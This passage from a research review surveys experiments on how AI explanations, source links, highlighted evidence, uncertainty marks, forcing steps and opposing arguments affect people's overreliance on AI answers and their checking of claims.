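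Two other experiments from 2026 found weaker versions of this effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised acceptance of correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without them (40.0%). *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* reports that explanations made people rely more on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction were better at telling good predictions from bad ones.

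Explanations don't always have this effect. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. With explanations, people agreed with correct AI answers 89.2% of the time, up from 62.5%, and recovered from wrong ones 47.5% of the time, up from 27.5%. An LSAT question contains the information needed to answer it, so readers can check each step of an explanation against the question. This fits Fok and Weld's view that explanations help when they let people verify the answer. By contrast, most of Theta's explanations contained facts that participants could not check without opening a source.

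Having evidence close at hand may also limit the harm. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) includes an experiment led by Greta Warren in which 208 people judged claims with the help of an AI's verdict and could open the evidence documents without leaving the task. They followed wrong advice 36% of the time without an explanation and 32% or 39% of the time with one, depending on its type. These differences weren't significant.

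About two-thirds of these participants opened all the documents, far more than opened links in Kim and colleagues' experiment. The researchers suggest this was because the documents were easier to reach, the explanations referred to them, and fact-checking felt more important than answering trivia. Their participants were also asked to judge claims, which is closer to being told to check them. Among people without an explanation, 83% opened all the documents, compared with 55% and 57% in the two groups with one. The explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading, but not enough to produce a measurable rise in overreliance.

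### How the AI's accuracy changes the result

Kim and colleagues made Theta right half the time to study right and wrong answers equally. With this even split, people were most accurate when they saw links without an explanation: they were right 52.6% of the time, compared with 51.5% when they saw links and an explanation. But current chatbots are right more than half the time on most factual questions, and explanations help people accept right answers.

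Suppose that Theta is right on a share *a* of questions and that people respond to right and wrong answers exactly as they did in the experiment. The percentage of questions they get right is then:

- With links only: 73.4*a* + 31.8(1 − *a*)
- With links and an explanation: 79.9*a* + 23.1(1 − *a*)

The two are equal when 8.7(1 − *a*) = 6.5*a*, which gives *a* ≈ 0.57, so links alone are better only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time.

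| What came with the answer | AI right 50% of the time | AI right 70% of the time | AI right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44.5% | 53.6% | 62.7% |
| Links | 52.6% | 60.9% | 69.2% |
| Explanation | 47.7% | 59.9% | 72.1% |
| Explanation and links | 51.5% | 62.9% | 74.2% |

Adding links to an explanation helps at every level of accuracy. The 57% is a rough figure because the differences of 8.7 and 6.5 points each have a standard error of about 3.5 points. In the same calculation with figures from Si and colleagues, passages alone beat passages plus an explanation only when the AI is right less than 58% of the time. With 16 people per group, the close match between 57% and 58% must be partly luck.

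The assumption that behaviour stays fixed is also doubtful, because people have less reason to check a more reliable system. Kim and colleagues' participants had no feedback, but a regular user who learned that Theta was right 90% of the time could score 90% by always agreeing with it. That is well above any score in the table, because participants lost many points by rejecting right answers.

Counting every mistake equally can also be misleading. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, people who saw only links would accept 68 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, compared with 77 for people who also saw an explanation. But the people who saw only links would reject 239 right answers, compared with 181 for the other group. Leaving out the explanation would be worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer did nearly seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one, which could easily be true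 for a question about a drug dose but is unlikely for a trivia question.

### Evidence that makes the error visible

Evidence can have a much larger effect when it shows people exactly where a claim fails. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (published November 2026) reports two experiments on claims about visits to a shopping website. In each experiment, 90 participants whose work involved data analysis rated ten claims from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). One group saw no explanation, one saw the code behind the claims, and one saw a panel showing each step of the analysis and its result.

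In the first experiment, every claim was correct. The average rating was 0.93 without an explanation, 2.44 with code and 2.55 with the panel. In the second, four of the ten claims were wrong. One was that the site had over 2,000 times as many visits from the United States as from Colombia, when the true ratio was 1,844. Participants rated the wrong claims 1.63 without an explanation, 0.03 with code and −2.17 with the panel. They still rated the correct claims 2.79 with the panel, so they had become better at telling correct claims from wrong ones, not just more critical.

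The panel was already open and showed both the wrong claim and the conflicting part of the analysis in red, so participants could give a low rating just by trusting the marking, without comparing the two. The marking was also always right, which would not be true of a real automatic checker. The experiment therefore shows what can happen once a system has found an error and pointed it out, which is very different from offering a link that people may not read. Participants also only rated the claims and made no decisions based on them.

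The results for code are more informative about unmarked evidence. People could see the code but nothing marked the errors, and ratings of wrong claims still fell by 1.6 points. Some people must have found the problems themselves, or at least become unsure. But code also raised ratings of correct claims almost as much as the panel did, although 17 of the 30 people who saw it in the first experiment were beginners at coding or had never coded. Some of them probably took the code as a good sign without being able to check it.

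### Better decisions and higher confidence

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, 45 people wrote that they had gone against the AI system, Theta, when its sources contradicted its answer. Several others wrote that having sources made its answers more credible. Sources can therefore make people surer of the right answer if they find a contradiction, or surer of the wrong one if they only see the links. Both effects raise average confidence, but only finding the contradiction leads to a better decision.

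Kim and colleagues asked participants to rate their confidence in their final answers from 1 to 7. When there was no explanation, links raised confidence from 4.55 to 5.50 if Theta was right and from 4.92 to 5.43 if it was wrong. Without links, participants were more confident when Theta was wrong. Links nearly eliminated that difference, so confidence corresponded slightly better to whether Theta was right.

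These averages include people who answered correctly, so they don't prove that the people Theta misled became more confident. When Theta was wrong and showed only links, 31.8% of participants still answered correctly. If those participants had all rated their confidence at 7, the rest would have averaged about 4.7, less than the average without links. If they had averaged 6, the rest would have averaged about 5.2. It seems likely that links made at least some misled people more confident, but the experiment can't show how many.

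Reading evidence can also make people more confident in wrong judgements. Si and colleagues found that people who read Wikipedia passages were more confident than people who read only ChatGPT's explanations, both when they were right and when they were wrong. The passages contained everything needed to judge the claim in only 81.5% of cases, so a person could read them carefully and still be confident in a wrong judgement.

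*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 46 physicians who treat skin conditions. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with passages from medical texts. They had to rate whether each passage supported the AI's answer before they could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong.

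The physicians' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought at least one passage supported the AI. When the AI was right and the physician was initially wrong, physicians switched to the AI's answer 77% of the time if a passage seemed supportive and 34% of the time if none did. When the AI was wrong and the physician was initially right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases if no passage seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did.

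The physicians' ratings did partly distinguish correct AI answers from wrong ones. They rated a passage as supportive in 71% of the cases where the AI could correct them, but also in 48% of those where it could mislead them. Chanda and colleagues think that physicians often mistook a passage on the right disease or drug for one that established the answer.

The passages may not have caused all of this difference. Every physician saw them, so the experiment did not test the same advice without sources. A physician who was already unsure of an answer might have been more likely both to see support in a passage and to defer to the AI. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to show physicians the same wrong answer with a passage that only matches the topic, with one that contradicts the answer, and with no passage. The finding about wrong advice also rests on only 48 decisions.

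## Experiments with source passages shown beside the claim

The physicians in the last experiment were shown passages from medical texts, but they had to work out which lines were relevant to the AI's answer. Several research groups have built interfaces that link each claim to the lines in the source that support or contradict it, so readers don't have to open a document and search it. In the formula for catching an error, these links mainly raise the chances of finding the relevant part and comparing it with the claim. They might also lead more people to look at the evidence, but most of the experiments can't show this because the researchers asked participants to examine it.

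### From claim to highlighted passage

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification*, illustrate how such an interface works with a sentence about Hurricane Harvey. According to the sentence, which comes from a summary of eight news articles, the storm intensified rapidly over unusually warm water in the Gulf of Mexico and made landfall in Texas as a Category 5 storm. The system handles it in four steps:

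1. A language model splits the sentence into claims that can be true or false separately. Here there are two, one about the warm water and one about the landfall.
2. Software searches the articles for sentences that resemble each claim in meaning or wording.
3. A language model reads those sentences and decides whether they support the claim, contradict it or leave it open.
4. The interface highlights the sentences in their original place and colours them by verdict.

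One article supports the first claim, but another contradicts the second by describing Harvey as a Category 4 hurricane at landfall. The summary sentence therefore appears partly green and partly red, and clicking on it leads to the article lines that support or contradict it.

The second step can't replace the third, because it measures only similarity of wording. Xu and colleagues define this as the share of the claim's words that also occur in the source sentence. If the claim is "Harvey made landfall as a Category 5 storm" and the source sentence is "Harvey made landfall as a Category 4 hurricane", six of the claim's eight words match. The score is a high 0.75, although the sentences disagree. The model then has to detect a single changed digit, much as a reader of Perplexity's answer had to notice the altered words around the correct £8,000. If the model misses it, the interface will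 show the contradicting sentence as support for the claim.

*Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024) links phrases in a summary to passages in the document it summarises. Resting the pointer on a phrase highlights the matching passage. The model makes these links after writing the summary, so they show where a claim could have come from, not necessarily what the model relied on. SymGen, which Lucas Torroba Hennigen and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds explicit references to fields in a data source as the text is generated. This suits a table of results better than a doctor's notes, which have no fields to refer to. A correct reference to a number also doesn't guarantee that the sentence around it is right.

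Links added after a summary is written are mostly accurate. Medical experts reviewed 159 of the links in *Traceable Text* and judged 129 completely correct. Another 18 connected phrases with slightly different meanings, and 12 were wrong, largely because the summary contained an error. Such failures can help a reader spot a made-up claim, which may have no link or may link to a related passage that contradicts it.

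### Finding errors in medical notes

The researchers tested the links by asking people questions about patients' medical notes. The analysis covered 20 people, most of them recruited from a patient and family advisory council. Each participant answered four questions about notes whose summaries contained real errors by GPT-4, two with the links and two without. The notes were short, typically about 300 words. Each question had five options, and participants had to tick every right option and no wrong one to be marked correct, so guessing would succeed about 3% of the time.

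Participants answered 70% of these questions correctly with the links (28 of 40) and 12.5% without them (5 of 40). They were also faster with the links, taking 1.8 minutes per question instead of 2.9. At those rates, someone would get about 23 questions right in an hour with the links and fewer than three without them.

This is a very large effect, but the researchers deliberately wrote questions that participants could answer correctly only by noticing that the summary and the note disagreed and then working out which to believe. The task therefore required checking, even if no one told participants to check. Links helped much less when experts had corrected the summaries, leaving no error to find. Participants then answered similar questions correctly 90% of the time with links and 75% without, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

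People without links were wrong seven times out of eight on the faulty summaries, but their confidence didn't differ detectably from that of people with links. They had only a short note and a short summary to compare, so having the source available was evidently not enough for them to catch the errors reliably, and nothing warned them that they had missed something.

At the end of the session, participants read one of their own medical notes for a few minutes, with no questions to answer. This comes closer to spontaneous checking, although they were thinking aloud on a video call. Six read the summary first and used the links to look up details, and three of them tried every link. Five began with the note and used the summary to make sense of it. The researchers describe only two people as using the links largely to check whether the summary was true. As with Wikipedia's references, people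 seemed to want to understand the subject more than to test the text. One participant found an error this way, in the doctor's note rather than the AI's summary.

### Reviewing the evidence for one claim

Attribution Gradients, the tool with the button that opens a source at the highlighted lines, deals with a harder case, in which several scientific papers disagree about a claim. When the reader clicks on a sentence in an AI's answer, the tool lists the claims in it, with coloured bars showing how many excerpts support each claim and how many contradict it. The bars also separate papers that report their own evidence from papers that only cite someone else's. If a paper only cites another study, the reader can expand the excerpt to see lines from that study.

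Kambhamettu and colleagues compared this tool with ChatDOC, a chatbot that answers questions about papers and links to the relevant passages. All 15 participants used both tools, on claims about whether recommendation algorithms change people's tastes and whether ChatGPT makes ideas less diverse. After reviewing the evidence for ten minutes, they rewrote the claim from memory to reflect what they had read. An outside doctoral student graded the revisions without knowing which tool the participant had used for each one.

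Revisions people wrote after using Attribution Gradients averaged a grade of 4.00, compared with 2.87 for ChatDOC, a gap of more than one standard deviation. They were also more specific, more faithful to the evidence and more factually correct. They didn't contain significantly more evidence, so the main benefit was that people described the papers' findings better.

Participants also took a memory test on whether each of ten findings had appeared in their sources. They scored 51.3% after using Attribution Gradients and 17.3% after using ChatDOC. The test favoured Attribution Gradients, because the researchers had picked the findings from that tool's list of excerpts. "I don't recall" also counted as wrong, and people gave that answer 60% of the time after using ChatDOC and 39% after using Attribution Gradients. Someone who had carefully read other parts of the same papers with ChatDOC could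 have scored close to zero, so the grades are better evidence than the memory scores.

Neither result shows whether people judged the claims correctly. The researchers asked a multiple-choice question about how well the evidence supported each claim, with options from "almost certainly true" to not justified by the evidence, but the paper doesn't report the results. Those results would be the most relevant measure for an overseer who has to accept or reject a claim.

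Even people told to review the evidence may look at only one side. All 15 participants clicked to display the excerpts that directly supported the claim, but only seven displayed those that directly contradicted it. The display still seems to have helped, since six people included evidence from both sides in their revisions after using Attribution Gradients, compared with two after using ChatDOC. One participant said scrolling through the chatbot's answers "funneled me into agreement".

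The bars can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Another doctoral student examined all 113 excerpts that participants might have seen. Every excerpt labelled as contradicting a claim did contradict it. But among the excerpts labelled as direct support, only 36% contained original data or results, while 40% contained theory, synthesis or interpretation. Readers would have to open the excerpts to notice this, because the lengths of the bars don't show it.

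The tool was also too slow for ordinary use, and the researchers had to find some of the cited papers by hand. They wanted to learn how well such a design could work at its best. The results therefore describe how people experienced with scientific papers did when they had well-prepared evidence and ten minutes to spend on one claim.

### Lower trust without more editing

In *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026), participants had more freedom over how much to check. They were scientists and engineers at NASA who edited AI-written drafts of about 300 words. One draft compared four papers on exploring and settling Mars, and the other defended one of those papers against likely criticism. A chatbot beside the draft answered questions about the papers. Participants worked remotely and unpaid, and the researchers suggested spending about 20 minutes on each task.

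PaperTrail, the interface under test, split each of the chatbot's answers into claims and matched them with claims in the papers. It also used red cards to list relevant claims from the papers that the answer had left out, which ordinary citations can't show. In the comparison version, users could click a highlighted sentence in the chatbot's answer to see the source text. Because both versions offered source passages, the experiment tested whether a more detailed display adds anything.

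| Measure | Source text on request | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the chatbot's model (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes (p = .015) |
| Reliance on the draft (0–1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No (p = .313) |
| Confidence in the edited text (1–7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No (p = .525) |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes (p = .026) |
| Clicks on evidence and related features | 8.26 | 12.47 | No (p = .137) |

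PaperTrail lowered trust, but people kept as much of the draft as before. Martin-Boyle and colleagues call this a gap between trust and behaviour. They describe the difference in clicks as "marginally significant", but a difference that large would occur about one time in seven even if the interface had no effect. More clicks could also mean that the display confused people.

The reliance score is based on edit distance, the number of words a person would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The researchers ignored common words such as "the", divided the distance by the length of the longer text, and subtracted the result from 1. A score of 1 means that the participant changed nothing. But correcting an error often means changing only a few words. If a draft has 200 counted words and five wrong figures, someone who checks everything and corrects all five scores 0.975,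 while someone who rewrites half the draft for style without checking anything scores about 0.5. The researchers did not assess the quality of the edited texts, so PaperTrail might have led people to correct more errors without affecting this score.

PaperTrail analysed the chatbot's answers, but the reliance score measured changes to the draft. For the evidence to affect the score, a participant had to ask the chatbot about a doubtful point in the draft, read the evidence beside the reply, and then edit the draft. Answers to new questions took about 90 seconds, though the pre-written questions had no such delay. One participant called the system "excruciatingly slow", and over half mentioned a lack of time.

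The analysis included only 26 people, so the study could also have missed a moderate change in reliance. If each person's two reliance scores were unrelated, the difference of 0.02 would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 0.14. The data don't rule out a drop of 0.1 in reliance, which would have been about as large as the drop in trust, relative to how much people varied.

These results exclude another 12 participants. Some had spent less than ten minutes on each task and never used the tools, some had typed gibberish, and some said the delays had kept them from engaging with the information. Excluding them makes sense in a test of how the interface affects people who use it, but a study of whether people check should count those who never used the tools. Those participants didn't look even though they were volunteers at a research organisation working on a task about evidence.

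It is also unclear whether the fall in trust was deserved, because the researchers didn't compare accurate answers with inaccurate ones. Any short answer leaves out much of what four papers contain, so even a good answer could come with a column of red cards. Participants who trusted the chatbot less may have found real faults or may just have reacted to the colour.

Some participants seem to have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort. One didn't believe that everything the AI wrote was accurate but "figured it was close enough to complete the task at hand". That was reasonable, since only a practice text about Mars was at stake. It also shows that people who need little trust to accept a draft can lose trust in the AI without changing their behaviour.

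### Highlighted passages and a half-wrong answer

Source passages can also raise trust. In *Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2024), 104 employees of a large technology company rated different ways of presenting the same answer about Beyoncé's films. About half of the answer was wrong. It dated *The Fighting Temptations* to 2002 and called *Austin Powers in Goldmember* a 2003 documentary in which she appeared with Foxxy Cleopatra. According to the Wikipedia text below the answer, *Goldmember* was a 2002 comedy and Foxxy Cleopatra was Beyoncé's character.

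Participants trusted the system more when it highlighted the relevant parts of the Wikipedia text, or linked them to the answer with reference numbers, than when it showed the same text unmarked. The marked passages contradicted the answer, so one might expect careful readers to trust the system less. Some people may reasonably have trusted it more because it made its mistakes easy to find. The order may also have affected the ratings, because everyone saw the unmarked version first. Participants only rated the designs, so the experiment doesn't show whether anyone would have accepted the wrong dates.

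The difference from PaperTrail probably arises because PaperTrail marks omissions in red, so even someone who reads none of the passages can see that something may be wrong. A highlighted passage or a reference number, however, looks like support until the reader compares it with the claim.

### Summaries of sixty documents

When a summary draws on many documents, a reader may not know which ones to look at. Xu and colleagues tested whether the arrangement of the documents helps. Their 18 participants each worked with three collections of 60 news articles, with one summary per collection. One layout was a plain list. Another put the most relevant articles nearest the summary and arranged them vertically to match the order of its sentences. The third grouped articles on similar subjects and placed a marker for each summary sentence near the articles that resembled it most.

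Participants got an average of 6.3 out of 10 tasks right with the list and 8.6 with either of the other layouts. They took 12.3 minutes with the list and 8.2 with the layout that followed the summary. But the improvement came mostly from tasks about relevance, such as which topics the articles covered. The layout made no clear difference to accuracy on the three tasks about whether the articles supported or contradicted the summary.

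The experiment didn't test whether steering readers towards doubtful claims works, so this result isn't evidence that it fails. All three layouts highlighted the same evidence and displayed the system's verdict on each claim, so participants who had to find the contradicted claim could look for that label. The layouts differed only in how easily people could find documents, which the labels already made fairly easy for these tasks.

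The clearest benefit is that readers can notice what a summary leaves out. One of the researchers' demonstrations used 60 articles, half about business and half about science. The markers for the summary's sentences appeared mainly among the business articles, while 26 of the science articles formed a largely separate group. A reader could see at once that the summary had largely ignored science, which checking its citations would not have revealed.

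### The shortest passage that gives the same answer

Shorter passages save more time. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran, 2026) describes journalists who use AI to extract officers' names from police use-of-force records, in a project covering more than 3,500 cases and 1.5 million pages. To be sure of an answer, the journalists often read the whole document, which can run to dozens of pages.

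Asking the AI which sentences it used works poorly. When Lin and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an older model, to pick out the sentences behind an answer, it could reproduce the answer from those sentences alone only 65% to 79% of the time, depending on the collection of documents. Their tool, BLIP, guarantees that the passage reproduces the answer. It ranks sections of the document by relevance and adds them one by one until the model gives the same answer as it did from the full text. It then removes sentences that the model doesn't need to produce that answer. The passage is minimal when removing any one of the remaining sentences would change the answer.

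In five collections of documents, the passages averaged between 3% and 11% of the full text, or roughly one to four pages of a 35-page police record. Lin and colleagues also report that "human review effort" falls to between 3% and 12% of that needed to read the whole document, but they calculated this from the length of the passages and didn't time anyone. Readers may take longer per line to judge a short extract because they lack the context.

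A passage can also reproduce an answer without supporting it. Lin and colleagues give the example of a model that has to average 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The number 3 is a minimal passage, because its average is also 3, but the reader can't use it to check the calculation. In another example, a model gives a paper's publication year, and the passage is a reference to a different paper from the same year.

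BLIP can also select a passage that supports a wrong answer. Suppose a police report names one officer on page 2 and corrects the name on page 30, but the model overlooks the correction. Removing page 30 doesn't change the model's answer, so BLIP would leave that page out. The journalist would then see a short, genuine passage that agrees with the wrong name. In the inequality for when checking is worthwhile, BLIP makes c, the effort of checking, much smaller, but for errors of this kind it may also bring d, the chance that a check reveals the error, close to zero. BLIP works better when the model has misread a sentence that is still in the passage, because the reader can then see the mistake.

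### What a cheaper check achieves

The experiments with readers differ in how much choice participants had about checking, which goes a long way towards explaining their results.

| Design | What it shows | Who decides to check | Main result | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traceable Text (Kambhamettu and colleagues) | Links from phrases in a summary to lines in the source | The questions required it | 70% correct on faulty summaries, against 12.5% without links | 20 |
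| Attribution Gradients (Kambhamettu and colleagues) | Supporting and contradicting excerpts, with a link to each source | The researchers assigned it | Revised claims graded 4.00, against 2.87 with a chatbot | 15 |
| PaperTrail (Martin-Boyle and colleagues) | Matched claims and omitted claims | Participants, while editing a draft | Lower trust, no detectable change in editing | 26 |
| Marked source text (Do and colleagues) | Highlights or reference numbers | Participants, while rating designs | Higher trust in a half-wrong answer | 104 |
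| Document layouts (Xu and colleagues) | Articles arranged by relevance or subject | The researchers assigned it | 8.6 of 10 tasks correct, against 6.3 with a list | 18 |

Better displays helped people a great deal when the task made them examine the evidence. The samples are small, but an increase from 5 correct answers to 28 is too large to be luck. The links behind this increase only pointed to lines in a short text that people could already read. With an interface like this, people whose job is to check AI summaries, and who do check them, could catch most errors instead of missing most of them.

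How much links would help other readers depends on how many of them check the claim. Suppose 1,000 readers see a wrong claim in a summary. Those who check it catch the error 12.5% of the time without links and 70% of the time with them, as in the experiment on medical notes. Everyone who doesn't catch the error accepts the claim half the time. The number of readers who check is hypothetical.

| Readers who look | Accept the error without links | Accept the error with links | Acceptance rate at which the links stop helping |
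|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 438 | 150 | None |
| 100 | 494 | 465 | 53.1% |
| 10 | 499 | 497 | 50.3% |

The last column shows how far acceptance could rise among readers who don't catch the error before it cancelled the benefit. If everyone looks, no increase could cancel it. If one reader in ten looks, an increase from 50% to just over 53% would be enough. Under the rough assumptions used earlier, the effect of links on trust in Li and Aral's experiment would produce an increase of about that size. If one reader in a hundred looks, almost any increase would cancel the benefit.

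More people might also check if checking took less effort, which would move a product up this table. The theory predicts this, and the large number of people who opened the documents in Greta Warren's fact-checking experiment is consistent with it. PaperTrail is the closest test among these designs, but both of its versions had source text a click away, so it couldn't show what happens when a passage replaces a bare link. To find out, researchers would have to give some users of a working product links and others passages, without telling either group to check, and then count how many look and how many wrong claims they accept.

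## Experiments with prompts, uncertainty marks and opposing arguments

People often ignore evidence shown beside an AI's answer, and neither telling them to check it nor holding them accountable has reliably changed that. Researchers have therefore tried making people decide for themselves before they see the answer, marking its uncertain parts, and presenting arguments against it.

Any of these measures could reduce overreliance just by making people more suspicious of every answer, right or wrong, so experiments need to count how often people reject right answers as well as how often they accept wrong ones.

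### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

A cognitive forcing function is a step that makes people stop and think before they decide. Clinicians use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" for this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) applied the idea to AI advice in *To Trust or to Think*. Their 199 online participants looked at photographs of meals and, for each one, had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate ingredient of similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons. For a quarter of the meals, it suggested replacing an ingredient that was not the main source of carbohydrates.

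Some participants saw the AI's suggestion immediately. Others first had to make their own decision, wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the image, or click a button. Buçinca and colleagues combined these three forcing steps in their main results.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
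| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

The forcing steps reduced overreliance and more than tripled the share of right answers on the meals the AI got wrong. But people with no AI did far better on those meals, so the steps undid less than half the harm from the AI's mistakes. On a stricter measure, which also required the best replacement, overreliance was 26% with a forcing step and 30% without, a difference that wasn't significant.

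Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. The 19-point gain on a quarter of the meals would alone have raised it by nearly 5 points, so accuracy must have fallen on the other meals. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people removed the right ingredient 72% of the time if they saw the suggestion immediately and 67% of the time with a forcing step. This gap could be due to chance, but forcing may have made people reject some good advice along with the bad.

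The experiment also does not show that making users decide first works better than making them wait 30 seconds or click a button, because the three steps did not differ significantly. Waiting or clicking may work just as well, and both take less effort.

A first judgement gives people something to compare with the AI's answer, but only if they know enough to make a good one. Even then, they may abandon it. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment answered every question alone before seeing the AI's answer, and still changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

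Buçinca and colleagues report that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most, but the average ratings show only a mild dislike. On a five-point scale, participants rated the system's complexity at 2.95 with a forcing step and 2.64 without. They also trusted the AI slightly less and were slightly less keen to use it often, but neither difference was significant. The stronger claim relies on a correlation between trusting or liking the AI more and doing worse on the meals it got wrong. This correlation could arise even if nobody disliked forcing, since someone who notices an AI's mistakes has good reason to like it less.

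The benefit also varied between people. When the AI was wrong, those who enjoy demanding mental work raised their score on the strict measure from 2% to 11%. The rest went from 3% to 6%, which wasn't a significant gain. On the easier measure, both groups improved by similar amounts.

*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) describes a later test in which 214 people did writing tasks with an AI that produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some participants had to answer questions about the plan's hidden assumptions. Others had to answer what-if questions about how the result would change if a key step were different, and a third group did both. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Doing both was no better and may have been worse. But participants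 thought the what-if questions were more helpful, so a company that chose its prompts by asking users would probably have picked the less effective type.

Questioning a plan could lead to verification, though it isn't verification itself. For instance, someone who notices that a plan treats every product review as genuine may then read the reviews to check.

### Marking what the AI is unsure of

A forcing step slows people down on every answer, including the many correct ones. Uncertainty marks are meant to focus people's effort on the claims most likely to be wrong.

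In Li and Aral's experiment, 817 people saw AI search answers with coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found content similar to the statement, and orange meant that it had found differing content or nothing relevant. The researchers chose the highlights themselves, using green for statements with valid references and orange for claims that other pages contradicted. Some answers had both colours and others only orange.

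Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.157 points on the seven-point scale, more than the 0.091 points by which links raised it. Trust was 0.338 points lower when an answer had only orange highlighting than when it had both colours. Li and Aral write that both versions reduced trust. But if each version appeared about half the time, then by their figures answers with both colours lost almost no trust and nearly all of the fall came from answers with orange alone, which would be a sensible response to a warning.

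People also spent 5.1 seconds less on each highlighted answer and made 0.41 fewer clicks. The count covers every mouse click, and neither the highlighted answers nor the plain ones had links to open, so the fall in clicks doesn't show that people checked fewer sources. Clicks fell by a similar amount, between 0.43 and 0.57, in the groups that saw an explanation of how AI search works, feedback from other users, or the same text presented as an ordinary search result. The fall in time is more informative because it was at least twice as large as in those groups. People may have given up sooner on answers with visible warnings. Li and Aral didn't ask them to make decisions, so we can't tell whether that helped.

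*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) measured participants' decisions and gave them links and a search panel. Each of the 192 participants answered eight difficult medical questions with two possible answers each. The AI's response was right on four and wrong on four. One group saw no uncertainty marks. A second saw one uncertainty score for the whole response. A third saw a diagram of the AI's main claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The fourth saw the text with uncertain words shaded red.

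| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| The whole response | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Each argument | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the uncertainty marks made people significantly more accurate. Shading individual words raised agreement with both right and wrong answers by nearly six points. Perhaps most words in a response were unshaded, which reassured people. The shading also reflected how likely the model was to choose each word, which can be low in a true claim that could be phrased several ways and high in a false one.

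The diagram reduced checking the most. People opened a link on 31.8% of questions with the diagram, compared with 55.7% without any marks. They also searched the web less often (24.7% against 34.2%). The other two kinds of mark didn't significantly reduce link opening or web searches.

It is less clear whether clicking less led to worse decisions. People with the diagram agreed with wrong answers about as often as people without marks, but the experiment was too small to detect a modest loss in accuracy. With 48 people in each group, the margin of error on a difference in accuracy is roughly seven points. When the AI was wrong in Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a link were right about 13 points more often than people who saw links but didn't open any. If opening a link made the same difference here, 24 fewer clicks per 100 questions would mean about three fewer right answers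 per 100 when the AI was wrong.

Clicking the links may also have been of limited use, because the questions were hard and some of the links were broken or irrelevant. One participant who described checking carefully and felt very confident was right only half the time.

People with the diagram were also less sure of their own answers, averaging 3.96 out of 5 compared with 4.25 without marks. They seem to have relied on the AI's uncertainty scores instead of looking elsewhere. One said there was no need to verify because the tool had managed to "summarize all key information". But the diagram also changed the layout of the response, so the scores may not have been what kept people from opening the links.

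These results depend on how accurate the marks are. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the AI's overconfident scores uncorrected, and some participants noticed that the scores didn't match the quality of the answers. More accurate marks might have helped people more.

### Arguments for both answers

Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who has seen an AI's answer, and knows that the AI is usually right, may look for reasons to agree with it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of whether simple forms of help could counter this. Both are part of research on scalable oversight, meaning ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do.

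In the first study, each of 192 participants answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first gave their own answer, then discussed the question with a chatbot, which they knew was right most of the time. The chatbot had answered three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read two AI-written arguments before the conversation, one for each possible answer.

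Participants were right 55% of the time on their own and 71% after talking with the chatbot. They would have scored 75% by always accepting its original answer. This design also made participants give their own judgement first, but people who began with little more than a guess had little basis for questioning the AI's answer.

People who read both arguments had a final accuracy of 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference wasn't significant. The arguments did improve accuracy on the questions the chatbot had originally got wrong, with no sign that they reduced it on the rest. If accuracy on the rest didn't change, a 4-point rise overall would mean a rise of about 16 points on the quarter of questions the chatbot got wrong. The researchers hadn't planned to analyse those questions separately, so the result needs repeating.

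Reading both arguments also made people move less towards the chatbot's answer in general. Because the chatbot was usually right, this made their stated probabilities less accurate overall.

Participants gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases where the chatbot had originally been wrong. In 20 of those 72, the chatbot itself gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40, the participant drew out a contradiction, pieced together useful information from several replies, or both. People therefore worked out that the chatbot was wrong in about one in five of the 192 cases. They had no outside sources, so even these catches were not verification, and they would have had nothing to find if the chatbot had been wrong but consistent.

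### Guided and unguided research

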